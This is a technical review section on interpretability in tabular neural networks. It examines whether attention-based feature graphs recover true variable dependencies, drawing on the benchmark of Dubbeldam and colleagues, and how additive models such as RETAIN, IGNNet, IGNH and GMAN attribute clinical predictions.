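$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.64\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.64&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.78&-2.22&0\\-2.22&4.56&-2.22\\0&-2.22&2.78\end{pmatrix}$$

Dubbeldam and colleagues call such dependencies "feature interactions", but a conditional dependence is not an interaction in the statistical sense. Height and weight, for example, depend on each other, yet their effects on a predicted risk might be additive.

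### Two kinds of artificial data

Each of the six datasets has ten variables. One is the target, chosen at random, and the other nine are inputs.

For three datasets, Dubbeldam and colleagues drew a random graph in which each of the 45 possible edges had a 26.7 percent chance of existing, or about 12 edges on average. They then drew a covariance matrix whose inverse has a zero wherever the graph lacks an edge, and sampled the rows from a multivariate normal distribution with that covariance, so all the dependencies in these data are linear.

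The other three datasets come from structural causal models, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Three random root variables feed ten other variables arranged in three layers, and each possible arrow from one layer to the next has a 50 percent chance of existing. Each of the ten is a smooth nonlinear function of its causes, such as $(x_1x_2+x_3^2)/3$, plus noise. The table omits the three roots.

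The researchers make the graph undirected by dropping the arrowheads and adding edges between variables that lost a shared root and between causes that share an effect. They join the causes because, once the effect is known, learning about one cause changes how likely the other is. For example, infections and drug reactions may be unrelated in general, but a patient who has a fever and no infection is more likely to be having a drug reaction.

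### Turning attention into a graph

The attention map of FT-Transformer, one of the four models, serves as an implicit graph. The other three models build a graph explicitly. *Fi-GNN* (2019) introduced FiGNN to predict clicks on advertisements. *T2G-Former* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined attention with a learned map of permitted links. INCE computes a vector for each edge, which its designers convert into a single number for the edge's strength.

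Dubbeldam and colleagues trained each model only to predict the target. For the three models other than INCE, they averaged the attention over test rows, layers and heads, set each variable's attention to itself to zero, and divided each row of the matrix by its largest remaining value. They rescaled the rows because a variable's attention shares sum to 1, so the shares for five true neighbours could not all be close to 1.

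The rescaling also discards how much attention a variable gives to itself. If a variable gives 50 percent of its attention to itself and 30 and 20 percent to two others, the two edges get strengths of 1 and 0.67. A variable that gives 98 percent to itself and 1.2 and 0.8 percent to the others gets the same two strengths, although the 98 percent suggests that it has no important neighbours.

The score is an AUROC for how well the strengths separate true edges from missing ones.

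### Edge recovery

These are the scores after training on 4,000 rows. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to estimate such graphs, serves as a baseline.

| Method | Normal data, average | Causal data 1 | Causal data 2 | Causal data 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| FiGNN | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| INCE | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| T2G-Former | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
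| BDgraph | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On average, the four neural networks recovered edges about as well as random guessing. BDgraph was almost perfect on the normal data, so those rows contained enough information to reconstruct the graph. BDgraph models only linear dependencies, which suits the normal data, and it did less well on the causal data. Dubbeldam and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the networks on up to 100,000 rows, but they did this for only two of the six datasets and did not tune the models.

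The averages hide some large differences between datasets. FT-Transformer beat BDgraph on the first causal dataset, but on the second it tended to give true edges less weight than pairs with no edge. Neither result means much by itself, because with only 45 possible edges, a random ranking typically scores about 0.1 above or below 0.5. An attention pattern unrelated to the graph could therefore score fairly well or fairly badly by chance.

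FiGNN's low scores may have another cause. It has no node for the target, so the researchers assigned zero strength to every edge to the target. If the target has more true edges than the average variable, this lowers the score regardless of what the model learned.

### Prediction with only the true edges

Dubbeldam and colleagues then retrained the networks with every false edge blocked. The table shows R², the share of the target's variation that a model explains, for the first causal dataset, where the gains were largest.

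| Model | 1,000 rows, all edges | 1,000 rows, true edges | 4,000 rows, all edges | 4,000 rows, true edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |

Using the true edges improved prediction in most cases, especially when data were scarce. FiGNN was the exception. The paper concludes that accurate structure is "a core driver of performance".

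However, blocking false edges also shows a model which inputs are direct neighbours of the target. FiGNN, the only model that did not benefit, cannot use that information because it has no target node. T2G-Former also benefited less when it was rebuilt without a target node. Much of the gain may therefore come from selecting the right inputs for the target, and little from the edges between inputs. The length-of-stay model of Guo and colleagues pools all its nodes and, like FiGNN, has no target node.

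A model can also predict well without the true graph. With 1,000 rows and no graph, TabPFN beat all four networks on four of the six datasets, even when the networks had only the true edges.

Yamchote, Win and colleagues (2025), in *Some Insights of Construction of Feature Graph to Learn Pairwise Feature Interactions*, ran a similar experiment on interactions in the statistical sense. Their main target was

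$$y = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5 + x_6 + \text{noise},$$

with independent inputs, and they supplied a graph attention model with many different graphs. Graphs with edges for both interacting pairs gave the lowest errors. Removing one of those edges raised the average error by at least 0.11, on a target with a standard deviation of about 2. The last steps of this network are an average and a linear function, so two variables can have a joint effect only if message passing brings them together.

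Edges between variables that did not interact acted as noise. With six variables, the fully connected graph still did almost as well as the graph with only the true edges. With more than about ten interacting pairs, the error of the fully connected model rose sharply and exceeded that of LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, while the model with only the true edges remained the best. Yamchote and colleagues also found that interacting variables did not need a direct edge if the network had enough layers to carry information along a longer path. A missing edge in a multi-layer model is therefore poor evidence that two variables do not interact.

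Both experiments show that correct edges can help a model, but they give no reason to expect that a fully connected model will find those edges by itself.

### Why training on predictions does not reveal the graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues point out that the training loss measures only errors in the target, so nothing in training directly encourages a correct graph. The normal data show how little of the graph a good prediction requires. If $K$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and all variables have an average of zero, the best prediction of the target $y$ is

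$$\hat y = -\sum_j \frac{K_{yj}}{K_{yy}}\,x_j .$$

In the drug example, this gives a predicted heart rate of 0.8 times the blood level plus zero times the dose, in standardised units. The formula uses only the target's row of $K$. Nine of the 45 possible edges involve the target. The other 36 link two inputs, and a model can get all of them wrong and still make the best possible prediction. The same is true of the causal data, where the target is independent of all other variables given its neighbours.

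The AUROC also counts the edges between inputs. A graph of ten variables has 90 directed edges, but in a one-layer model only the nine that lead into the target need to be right. A model that ranked those nine perfectly and the other 81 at random would score only about 0.60. A result near 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that the graph as a whole does not describe the data, but much weaker evidence that the model failed to pick out the variables that matter for its prediction.

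Even the target's own row of attention weights can look wrong in a model that predicts well. Dubbeldam and colleagues expect attention to fall towards zero between conditionally independent variables. But a network can also give an irrelevant variable a large share of attention and make its message very small, as BERT does with punctuation. *Fi-GNN* describes a related experiment in which removing the learned attention weights did less harm than removing the separate transformations applied to the messages on each edge. A heat map of FiGNN's attention therefore omits the more useful part.

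Yan and colleagues exclude links from a variable to itself, so even when a variable has no true neighbours, all its attention is still divided among the others.

### Describing the data or describing the model

A weight can fail this test and still describe the model faithfully. Suppose a network predicts heart rate partly from the dose, even though the blood level would be enough. A heavy weight on the dose would then misrepresent the dependencies in patients but accurately reflect what the network uses. When designers tie attention to co-occurrence statistics, as Choi and colleagues did, a weight can instead match the data but misrepresent how the network makes its predictions.

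Gorishniy and colleagues ranked FT-Transformer's input variables by the output token's attention to them, averaged over rows, heads and layers. They compared this ranking with permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one column's values are shuffled across rows. On a dataset of California house prices, the rank correlation was 0.81. Integrated gradients, which are slower to compute, reached 0.84 against the same benchmark.

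Gorishniy and colleagues compared attention and integrated gradients separately with permutation importance, and they warn that similar scores do not mean the two methods agree with each other. Dubbeldam and colleagues, however, describe this result as a high correlation between the two.

Permutation importance depends on what the trained model does, so the 0.81 is evidence that attention describes the model. That figure covers eight individual variables, averaged over a whole dataset. It doesn't evaluate edges or individual predictions, so it is consistent with FT-Transformer's failure to recover true edges.

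The artificial data could also provide evidence about whether attention weights describe the model. On the first normal dataset, FT-Transformer explained 79.8 percent of the target's variation after training on 4,000 rows, almost the same as BDgraph's 79.9 percent. A network that comes this close to the best linear prediction must be using roughly the right information. If its attention still ranked the target's neighbours no better than chance, the weights would probably be a poor description of the model as well as of the data. Checking this requires a separate score for the edges into the target, but the published score combines all the edges.

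### Pictures of plausible links

Before this test, most designers of such models had offered pictures as evidence for their graphs. For advertising data, *Fi-GNN* reports strong links for a website's category and identity, which makes sense because both describe the site. The hour of the day also had strong links, supposedly because people use their phones at any time. A device's address and identity had weak links, supposedly because they identify a user and seldom change. The opposite pattern would have been just as easy to justify. For instance, one could explain strong links for a device's identity by saying that who a person is affects which sites they visit and when.

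Yan and colleagues consider it reasonable that their house-price graph links income with household size. The graph also links longitude with house age, number of rooms and population, which they attribute to "dataset bias". But longitude helps separate California's coast from its interior, so these dependencies could be real. Researchers who judge links by how sensible they sound can reject real dependencies as well as accept false ones.

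Their medical example has the same problem. They link height with weight and weight with blood pressure, but call a link between height and blood pressure meaningless. But at 90 kilograms, someone 160 centimetres tall is obese and someone 195 centimetres tall is not. Height therefore probably helps predict blood pressure even when weight is known, which is the condition for an edge in the true graph.

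Earlier tests of TabNet and Table2Graph also used artificial data, but the graphs were compared only by eye. The inputs in those data were independent of one another and linked only to the target, so there was no structure among them to find.

### Limits of the test

The artificial tables are much simpler than hospital records. They have ten numerical variables and no categorical ones such as diagnosis, and there are only six graphs. Dubbeldam and colleagues argue that models that fail on such small graphs are unlikely to succeed on larger, real ones. This is reasonable, but the four models do not include Guo and colleagues' GAT or any of Xu and colleagues' stroke models, so the result applies to the clinical models only by analogy.

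Averaging may also have hidden some correct edges. If one of eight heads found the true graph and the other seven followed different patterns, the average could easily look random. The test also averaged all the layers, whereas Yan and colleagues showed the graph from T2G-Former's first layer, where the node labels are most accurate. Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that averaging might obscure some signals, but say they found no strong evidence that another method would change the conclusion. They do not report scores for single heads or layers.

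### Reading a clinical edge

These results give clinicians no good reason to treat an edge in a learned feature graph as a medical relationship. Nobody has shown that a clinical model's graph recovers real dependencies better than chance, and the training objective doesn't require it to.

Even a perfectly recovered graph would need careful interpretation, because its edges depend on which columns the table includes and how precisely they were measured. If a hospital did not record the drug's level in the blood, the graph would have an edge between dose and heart rate. It would also have that edge if the hospital recorded the level imprecisely, because the dose would still add some information about the heart rate.

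The way patients enter a dataset can create edges too. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10 percent of people, and a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. The second disease then appears in 10 percent of admitted patients who have the first and in all of those who don't. The two diseases are strongly dependent in the hospital's records, although neither affects the other. Intensive care patients are a heavily selected group, so some of the true edges in their data may arise this way.

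Guo and colleagues checked their ten leading interactions against published medical research, but such a check does not show whether two variables are directly dependent. Studies mostly report associations, and variables at opposite ends of a chain are also associated. A search for dose and heart rate would find plenty of support for an edge between them, even though the true graph has none.

The value of a match also depends on how often random pairs of variables have one. If supporting publications existed for 90 percent of all pairs of common variables, ten randomly chosen edges would all have support 35 percent of the time. Researchers could measure this rate by mixing a model's top edges with random ones and asking clinicians to judge them without knowing which are which. If the top edges did better, that would be evidence that they describe real medical relationships, but it would not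 show that the model uses them. A more direct way to test whether two variables depend on each other would be to estimate the dependence with a statistical method designed for that purpose and check the result in new patients.

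## Models whose contributions can be computed exactly

Some models have importance scores that include the content of the messages, which the interaction score of Guo and colleagues omits. These models give each variable or measurement a number, and the numbers add up to the output by construction.

This property, additivity, is a stricter standard for an intrinsic explanation than only requiring that it come from inside the model, because an additive explanation accounts for the whole output. Additivity is still not enough, because the same total can be divided in many ways. For example, a model could assign a patient's entire risk to age, and the sum would still be exact. Each number must therefore also come from the variable it is named after.

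### RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues introduced RETAIN, an early clinical model of this kind, in 2016. It works on the codes from a patient's successive visits and uses no graph. Each code $k$ has a learned vector $e_k$, and a visit's vector is the sum of its codes' vectors.

Two recurrent networks read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One gives visit $j$ a share of attention $\alpha_j$, and the shares sum to 1 over the visits. The other gives the visit a vector $\gamma_j$ with entries between −1 and 1, which can shrink or reverse each coordinate of the visit's vector. With output weights $u$ and a constant $b$, the log-odds of the outcome are

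$$z = b + \sum_j \alpha_j\; u\cdot\Big(\gamma_j \odot \sum_k x_{jk}\,e_k\Big),$$

where $x_{jk}$ is 1 if code $k$ appears at visit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Once the networks have set the weights, the rest is linear, so the output splits into one term for each code at each visit:

$$c_{jk} = \alpha_j\,\big[u\cdot(\gamma_j \odot e_k)\big]\,x_{jk}.$$

The contribution therefore multiplies the attention by the code's vector, the output weights and the input value. Suppose an invented patient has had two visits, and a model of this kind predicts heart failure:

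| Code | Visit | Attention on the visit | Content of the code | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | Latest | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Normal heart scan | Latest | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Irregular heartbeat | Earlier | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

Attention alone would give the most weight to the latest visit and would not distinguish the cough from the scan. The contributions show that the irregular heartbeat at the earlier visit raises the risk most and that the normal scan lowers it. They also have a natural reference point, because an absent code contributes exactly zero.

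Like deleting an edge, however, deleting a code can change the remaining weights, because both recurrent networks compute them from the whole history. If removing the irregular heartbeat raised the latest visit's attention to 0.9, the log-odds would fall from 0.32 to −0.36, a drop of 0.68 instead of 0.60.

### IGNNet

*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Alkhatib, Ennadir and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of exact contributions to feature graphs. Its model, IGNNet, uses the Pearson correlation between two variables in the training data as the weight of the edge between them, instead of learning attention weights. An edge's weight can therefore be negative and is the same for every patient. IGNNet leaves out edges with correlations weaker than 0.2, or weaker than 0.05 if no pair reaches 0.2.

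Each variable starts as a vector, and six message-passing layers update it. In each layer, node $i$ computes

$$h_i' = \varphi\Big(W\big(\delta_{ii}h_i + \sum_{u \in N(i)}\delta_{iu}h_u\big)\Big),$$

where $\delta_{iu}$ is the correlation, $\delta_{ii}$ is the weight of the node's edge to itself, and $\varphi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A further network then reduces each node's final vector to a single number $g_i$ between 0 and 1. The log-odds are a weighted sum of these numbers:

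$$z = b + \sum_i w_i\,g_i .$$

The term $w_i g_i$ is the variable's contribution. On a laptop, IGNNet took between 4 and 11 milliseconds per row.

The sign of a contribution is easy to misread. Because $g_i$ is never negative, the contribution $w_i g_i$ has the same sign for every patient. Alkhatib and colleagues give an example in which the model uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They raised one person's capital gain from 2,885 to 6,000, and the predicted probability rose from 0.495 to 0.944. The contribution of capital gain rose from −3.67 to −0.82 but stayed negative. A reader who sees only the second contribution would think that a capital gain of 6,000 counted against a high income, although it was far above the average of 1,068. Subtracting the variable's average contribution would give a sign relative to a typical person.

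### Whether the number belongs to the variable

By the last layer, a node in IGNNet has received messages from its neighbours six times, so its number may partly reflect other variables. Alkhatib and colleagues address this with three design rules. Each variable keeps its own node throughout, each node exchanges messages only with variables it is correlated with, and each node gives a high weight to its own vector, on average 70 to 90 percent of the sum in each layer.

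Over six layers, this preserves only part of a node's own information. If a node keeps 90 percent in each layer, about 53 percent of the final mixture has never left the node, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. If it keeps 70 percent, only about 12 percent has never left. These are rough estimates, because the network also has nonlinear functions and connections that skip layers, and some of a node's information comes back from its neighbours.

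Their examples show when this matters. In the census example, the log-odds and the contribution of capital gain both rose by 2.85, as if the contribution came entirely from that variable.

The other example predicts whether a telephone customer will leave, and two of the variables, daytime charges and daytime minutes, have a correlation above 0.99. Alkhatib and colleagues lowered only the charges, by one standard deviation, and the predicted probability fell from 0.565 to 0.297. In log-odds, this is a fall of 1.12:

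| Contribution | Before | After | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime charges | 1.06 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Daytime minutes | 0.99 | 0.50 | 44% |
| All other variables | – | – | 26% |

The contribution of the minutes fell by more than that of the charges, even though the minutes had not changed. The researchers say this reflects the interaction between the two variables. It also means that the contribution labelled "daytime minutes" depends heavily on the charges. Hospital tables contain many such pairs, including systolic and mean blood pressure, and a doctor who read the two contributions separately could be misled about which measurement mattered.

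Giving more weight to each node's edge to itself would mix the variables less, but would lower accuracy somewhat. When Alkhatib and colleagues raised this weight above 90 percent, AUROC fell on 20 of 30 datasets and rose on six. Most changes were small, but on one artificial dataset AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.717. Using one message-passing layer instead of six would also reduce the mixing, but one layer generally predicted less well.

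If IGNNet's graph had no edges, each number would depend on only one variable, and the model could not represent interactions. Alkhatib and colleagues list this as a limitation for data whose variables are uncorrelated. For example, in the artificial data of Yamchote and colleagues, the target depends on the product of two independent variables. A graph of correlations would have no edge between them, so IGNNet could not learn their joint effect.

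### Agreement with SHAP values

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that IGNNet's contributions should equal the true SHAP values. To test this, they compared the contributions with estimates from KernelSHAP, which samples combinations of variables and approaches the true values as the number of samples increases. They used 500 test rows from each of 35 datasets and measured agreement with cosine similarity and rank correlation. Agreement generally rose with more sampling, and they conclude that the contributions are "aligned with the true Shapley values".

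A rising curve is weaker evidence than this suggests. More sampling removes noise from the estimates, which would bring them closer to any score even moderately related to the true values. The level at which the curves flatten matters more, but the paper reports a trend and does not summarize the final agreement.

Node contributions may also differ from SHAP values because each node mixes in values from other nodes. Suppose a model has two nodes, temperature and heart rate, and each keeps 80 percent of its own value and takes 20 percent of the other's. The output weights are 1 for temperature and 3 for heart rate. A patient has a temperature one unit above average and an average heart rate, with averages set to zero. The nodes then hold 0.8 and 0.2, so their contributions are 0.8 and 0.6. The SHAP values are 1.4 for temperature and 0 for heart rate, because the patient's average heart rate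 has no effect on the output. Both explanations add up to 1.4, so additivity is not a basis for choosing between them.

### Accuracy of IGNNet

On the 35 datasets, IGNNet had an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.883 for XGBoost. It scored higher than XGBoost on 18 datasets, lower on 14 and the same on three. Alkhatib and colleagues also compared it with random forests, an ordinary neural network and TabNet, and found no statistically significant difference between any two models.

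The losses could still matter for a particular task. For electricity prices, IGNNet scored 0.901 and XGBoost scored 0.973. The comparison may also favour IGNNet somewhat, because XGBoost ran with its default settings, while the researchers chose IGNNet's design using three datasets, two of which are among the 35.

They also trained an opaque version, which passes the nodes' full vectors to a nonlinear network instead of reducing each to one number. It ranked slightly higher across the datasets, but the difference was not significant. Making the output additive therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on these data.

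### IGNH and mixed columns

IGNNet suits numerical data best because it turns each category into a separate node, so a column with hundreds of diagnosis codes becomes hundreds of nodes. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Heterogeneous Tabular Data* (Alkhatib and Boström, 2024) adapts the design to tables with both numerical and categorical columns. Its model, IGNH, keeps one node per column and learns a vector for each category.

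To measure the association between two columns, IGNH uses the Pearson correlation if both are numerical and the Kendall correlation if both are categorical. If one is numerical and the other categorical, it correlates the numerical values with a yes-or-no flag for each category and averages the results. It keeps an edge between the columns if their association is statistically significant. In a table with 100,000 rows, even correlations as weak as 0.007 are significant, although such edges carry very weak messages.

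Two of these choices are questionable for hospital data. The Kendall correlation depends on the order of the categories, but insurance types and hospital units have no natural order, so the edge depends on an arbitrary numbering. Averaging is a worse problem, because the correlations for the two categories of a yes-or-no column cancel. If age has a correlation of 0.3 with having diabetes, it has a correlation of −0.3 with not having diabetes, and the average is zero. Unless the software treats two-category columns differently from the published description, IGNH would have no edge between age and diabetes, however strong their association.

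These problems affect which variables exchange messages, but the contributions still add up exactly. Across 30 datasets, IGNH scored higher than XGBoost on 19, lower on nine and the same on two. The overall difference was not significant, though IGNH did significantly better than random forests and TabNet. On one of the datasets, about 102,000 US hospital records of patients with diabetes, IGNH scored 0.691 and XGBoost 0.694.

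Alkhatib and Boström repeated the comparison with KernelSHAP and again found that the similarity rose with more sampling. They report that the contributions "are the same as the Shapley attributions", a stronger claim than the curves can support.

### GMAN and sparse medical histories

*Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) introduced GMAN, a model for records in which patients have different tests at irregular times. Each type of test has its own graph, whose nodes are the patient's measurements in order of time. A later version of the paper, *SUPERMAN* (2025), renames the model SuperMAN.

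In the simplest case, a small network $\psi$ turns each measurement $x_w$ into a number, and a learned function $\rho$ weights it according to the time between two measurements. The contribution of a test is

$$C = \sum_j\sum_w \rho(t_w - t_j)\,\psi(x_w),$$

where $j$ and $w$ both run over all the measurements of that test. The model adds up the contributions of the tests to get its output. No information passes between different tests, so the creatinine total depends only on the creatinine measurements and their dates. At the level of whole tests, GMAN avoids the mixing that affects IGNNet.

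Mixing returns at the level of single measurements. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues define the contribution of measurement $j$ as everything that reaches its node:

$$c_j = \sum_w \rho(t_w - t_j)\,\psi(x_w).$$

Suppose a patient had a normal creatinine result with $\psi = 0.2$ and later a high one with $\psi = 1.0$, and each measurement counts fully at its own node and half at the other. The published definition gives contributions of 0.7 for the normal result and 1.1 for the high one. Crediting each number to the measurement it came from would give 0.3 and 1.5. Both versions add up to 1.8, but the published definition credits the normal result with more than twice what its own value adds.

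This matters because Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use the contributions of single measurements to identify critical phases of a disease. In their noise tests, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 500 days to the time gaps lowered AUROC for Crohn's disease by less than 1 percent. The predictions therefore depended little on exact timing, which is another reason for caution.

### What grouping adds and hides

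A model that adds a separate contribution from each test cannot represent every pattern. Suppose the risk is high only when exactly one of two test results is abnormal. Let the first test contribute $a_0$ when normal and $a_1$ when abnormal, and the second $b_0$ and $b_1$. To represent this pattern, $a_1+b_0$ and $a_0+b_1$ must both be above some threshold, and $a_0+b_0$ and $a_1+b_1$ must both be below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total, $a_0+a_1+b_0+b_1$.

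GMAN therefore lets researchers group tests. Another network combines the vectors of the tests in each group and can represent interactions among them, but GMAN computes only one contribution for the whole group. If six white blood cell counts are in one group, a doctor can see how much they raise or lower the risk together, but not which count is responsible or how the counts interact.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured the trade-off on data from Danish health registries. They used 17 routine laboratory tests to distinguish 8,567 people who were later diagnosed with Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, from the same number who were not. The best of the other models, a recurrent network called GRU-D, had an AUPRC of 0.834.

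| Grouping of the 17 tests | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Every test separate | 0.797 |
| Seven biological groups | 0.839 |
| Mostly pairs | 0.815 |
| Standard laboratory panels | 0.791 |
| Groups derived from the data | 0.790 |
| Broad categories | 0.752 |

Only the version with seven biological groups beat GRU-D, and only by 0.006. The version that computes a separate contribution for every test scored 0.037 below GRU-D. Grouping lets the model capture more patterns in principle, but it doesn't guarantee better predictions. The version with broad categories did worse than the one with no groups.

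The researchers report that platelets and calprotectin, a marker of inflammation measured in stool, raise the predicted risk, while lymphocytes lower it. These results come from a model that keeps the tests separate. The researchers trained a new model for each grouping of tests, so the results cannot explain the predictions of the more accurate model.

### The reported gain for deaths in intensive care

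The 2025 extended abstract on GMAN also reports a large gain in predicting death in hospital. On 11,988 intensive care stays from PhysioNet 2012, it gives an AUROC of 0.766 for GMAN and 0.725 for the best of nine other models.

However, the scores and standard deviations of all nine models match those in *Graph-Guided Network for Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Time Series* (Zhang, Zeman and colleagues, 2021), where the models predicted length of stay. Either GMAN predicted a different outcome from the models in the comparison, or the table has the wrong label. In both cases, the table is not evidence that GMAN predicts death better than those models.

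GMAN's 0.766 would also be a poor score for predicting death, since GARLIC and RETAIN both scored above 0.83 on the same number of stays from this collection.

The later version of the GMAN paper replaces the mortality result with one for stays of more than 72 hours. GMAN has an AUPRC of 0.974, compared with 0.970 for the next-best model. About 93 percent of the patients stayed that long, so a random ranking would score about 0.93. The lead of 0.004 is about as large as the variation between runs.

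### The designs compared

The explainable boosting machine is a useful reference for the other designs.

| Model | What adds up to the output | Sign of an effect | Interactions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | A number for each code at each visit | Shown | Hidden in the weights | AUROC 0.831 for death in hospital; GARLIC 0.864 |
| IGNNet | A number for each variable | Shown, but needs an average for comparison | Hidden in the variables' numbers | Average AUROC 0.881 on 35 datasets; XGBoost 0.883 |
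| IGNH | A number for each variable | As for IGNNet | As for IGNNet | Above XGBoost on 19 of 30 datasets, below on nine |
| GMAN, separate tests | A number for each test and measurement | Shown | None between tests | AUPRC 0.797 for Crohn's disease; GRU-D 0.834 |
| GMAN, grouped tests | A number for each group | Shown for the group | Hidden within groups | AUPRC 0.839 for Crohn's disease; GRU-D 0.834 |
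| Explainable boosting machine | A number for each variable and selected pair | Shown | Shown for the selected pairs | Level with a deep network on length of stay |

Only the boosting machine shows an interaction as a separate number. The graph designs either exclude interactions or include them in the contributions of single variables or groups. Their exact contributions are therefore little help to a clinician who wants to know which combinations of variables matter, which was the original reason for using feature graphs.

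One can check whether a contribution depends only on its own variable by changing another variable and seeing whether the contribution changes. In the boosting machine, the other variables' single-variable terms stay the same, and the only pairwise terms that can change are those that include the changed variable. In GMAN with separate tests, the totals of the other tests stay the same. RETAIN and IGNNet can fail this check, because changing one input can alter the weights or messages that determine the contributions of others.

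### Effects in the model and effects in patients

Alkhatib and colleagues suggest that users can change the value of an important variable to alter a prediction. This does alter the prediction, but it doesn't necessarily change the outcome. For example, cutting a customer's daytime charges may lower the predicted risk that the customer will leave, even if the customer is no more likely to stay.

A feature's contribution to a prediction can be exact and large even if the feature does not cause the disease. Calprotectin, for example, does not cause Crohn's disease, but a model can use both the test result and the fact that someone ordered the test. Doctors commonly use the test to detect inflammatory bowel disease, so a patient who has had one may already have had symptoms that worried a doctor. Declining the test would remove its contribution without making the patient any healthier.
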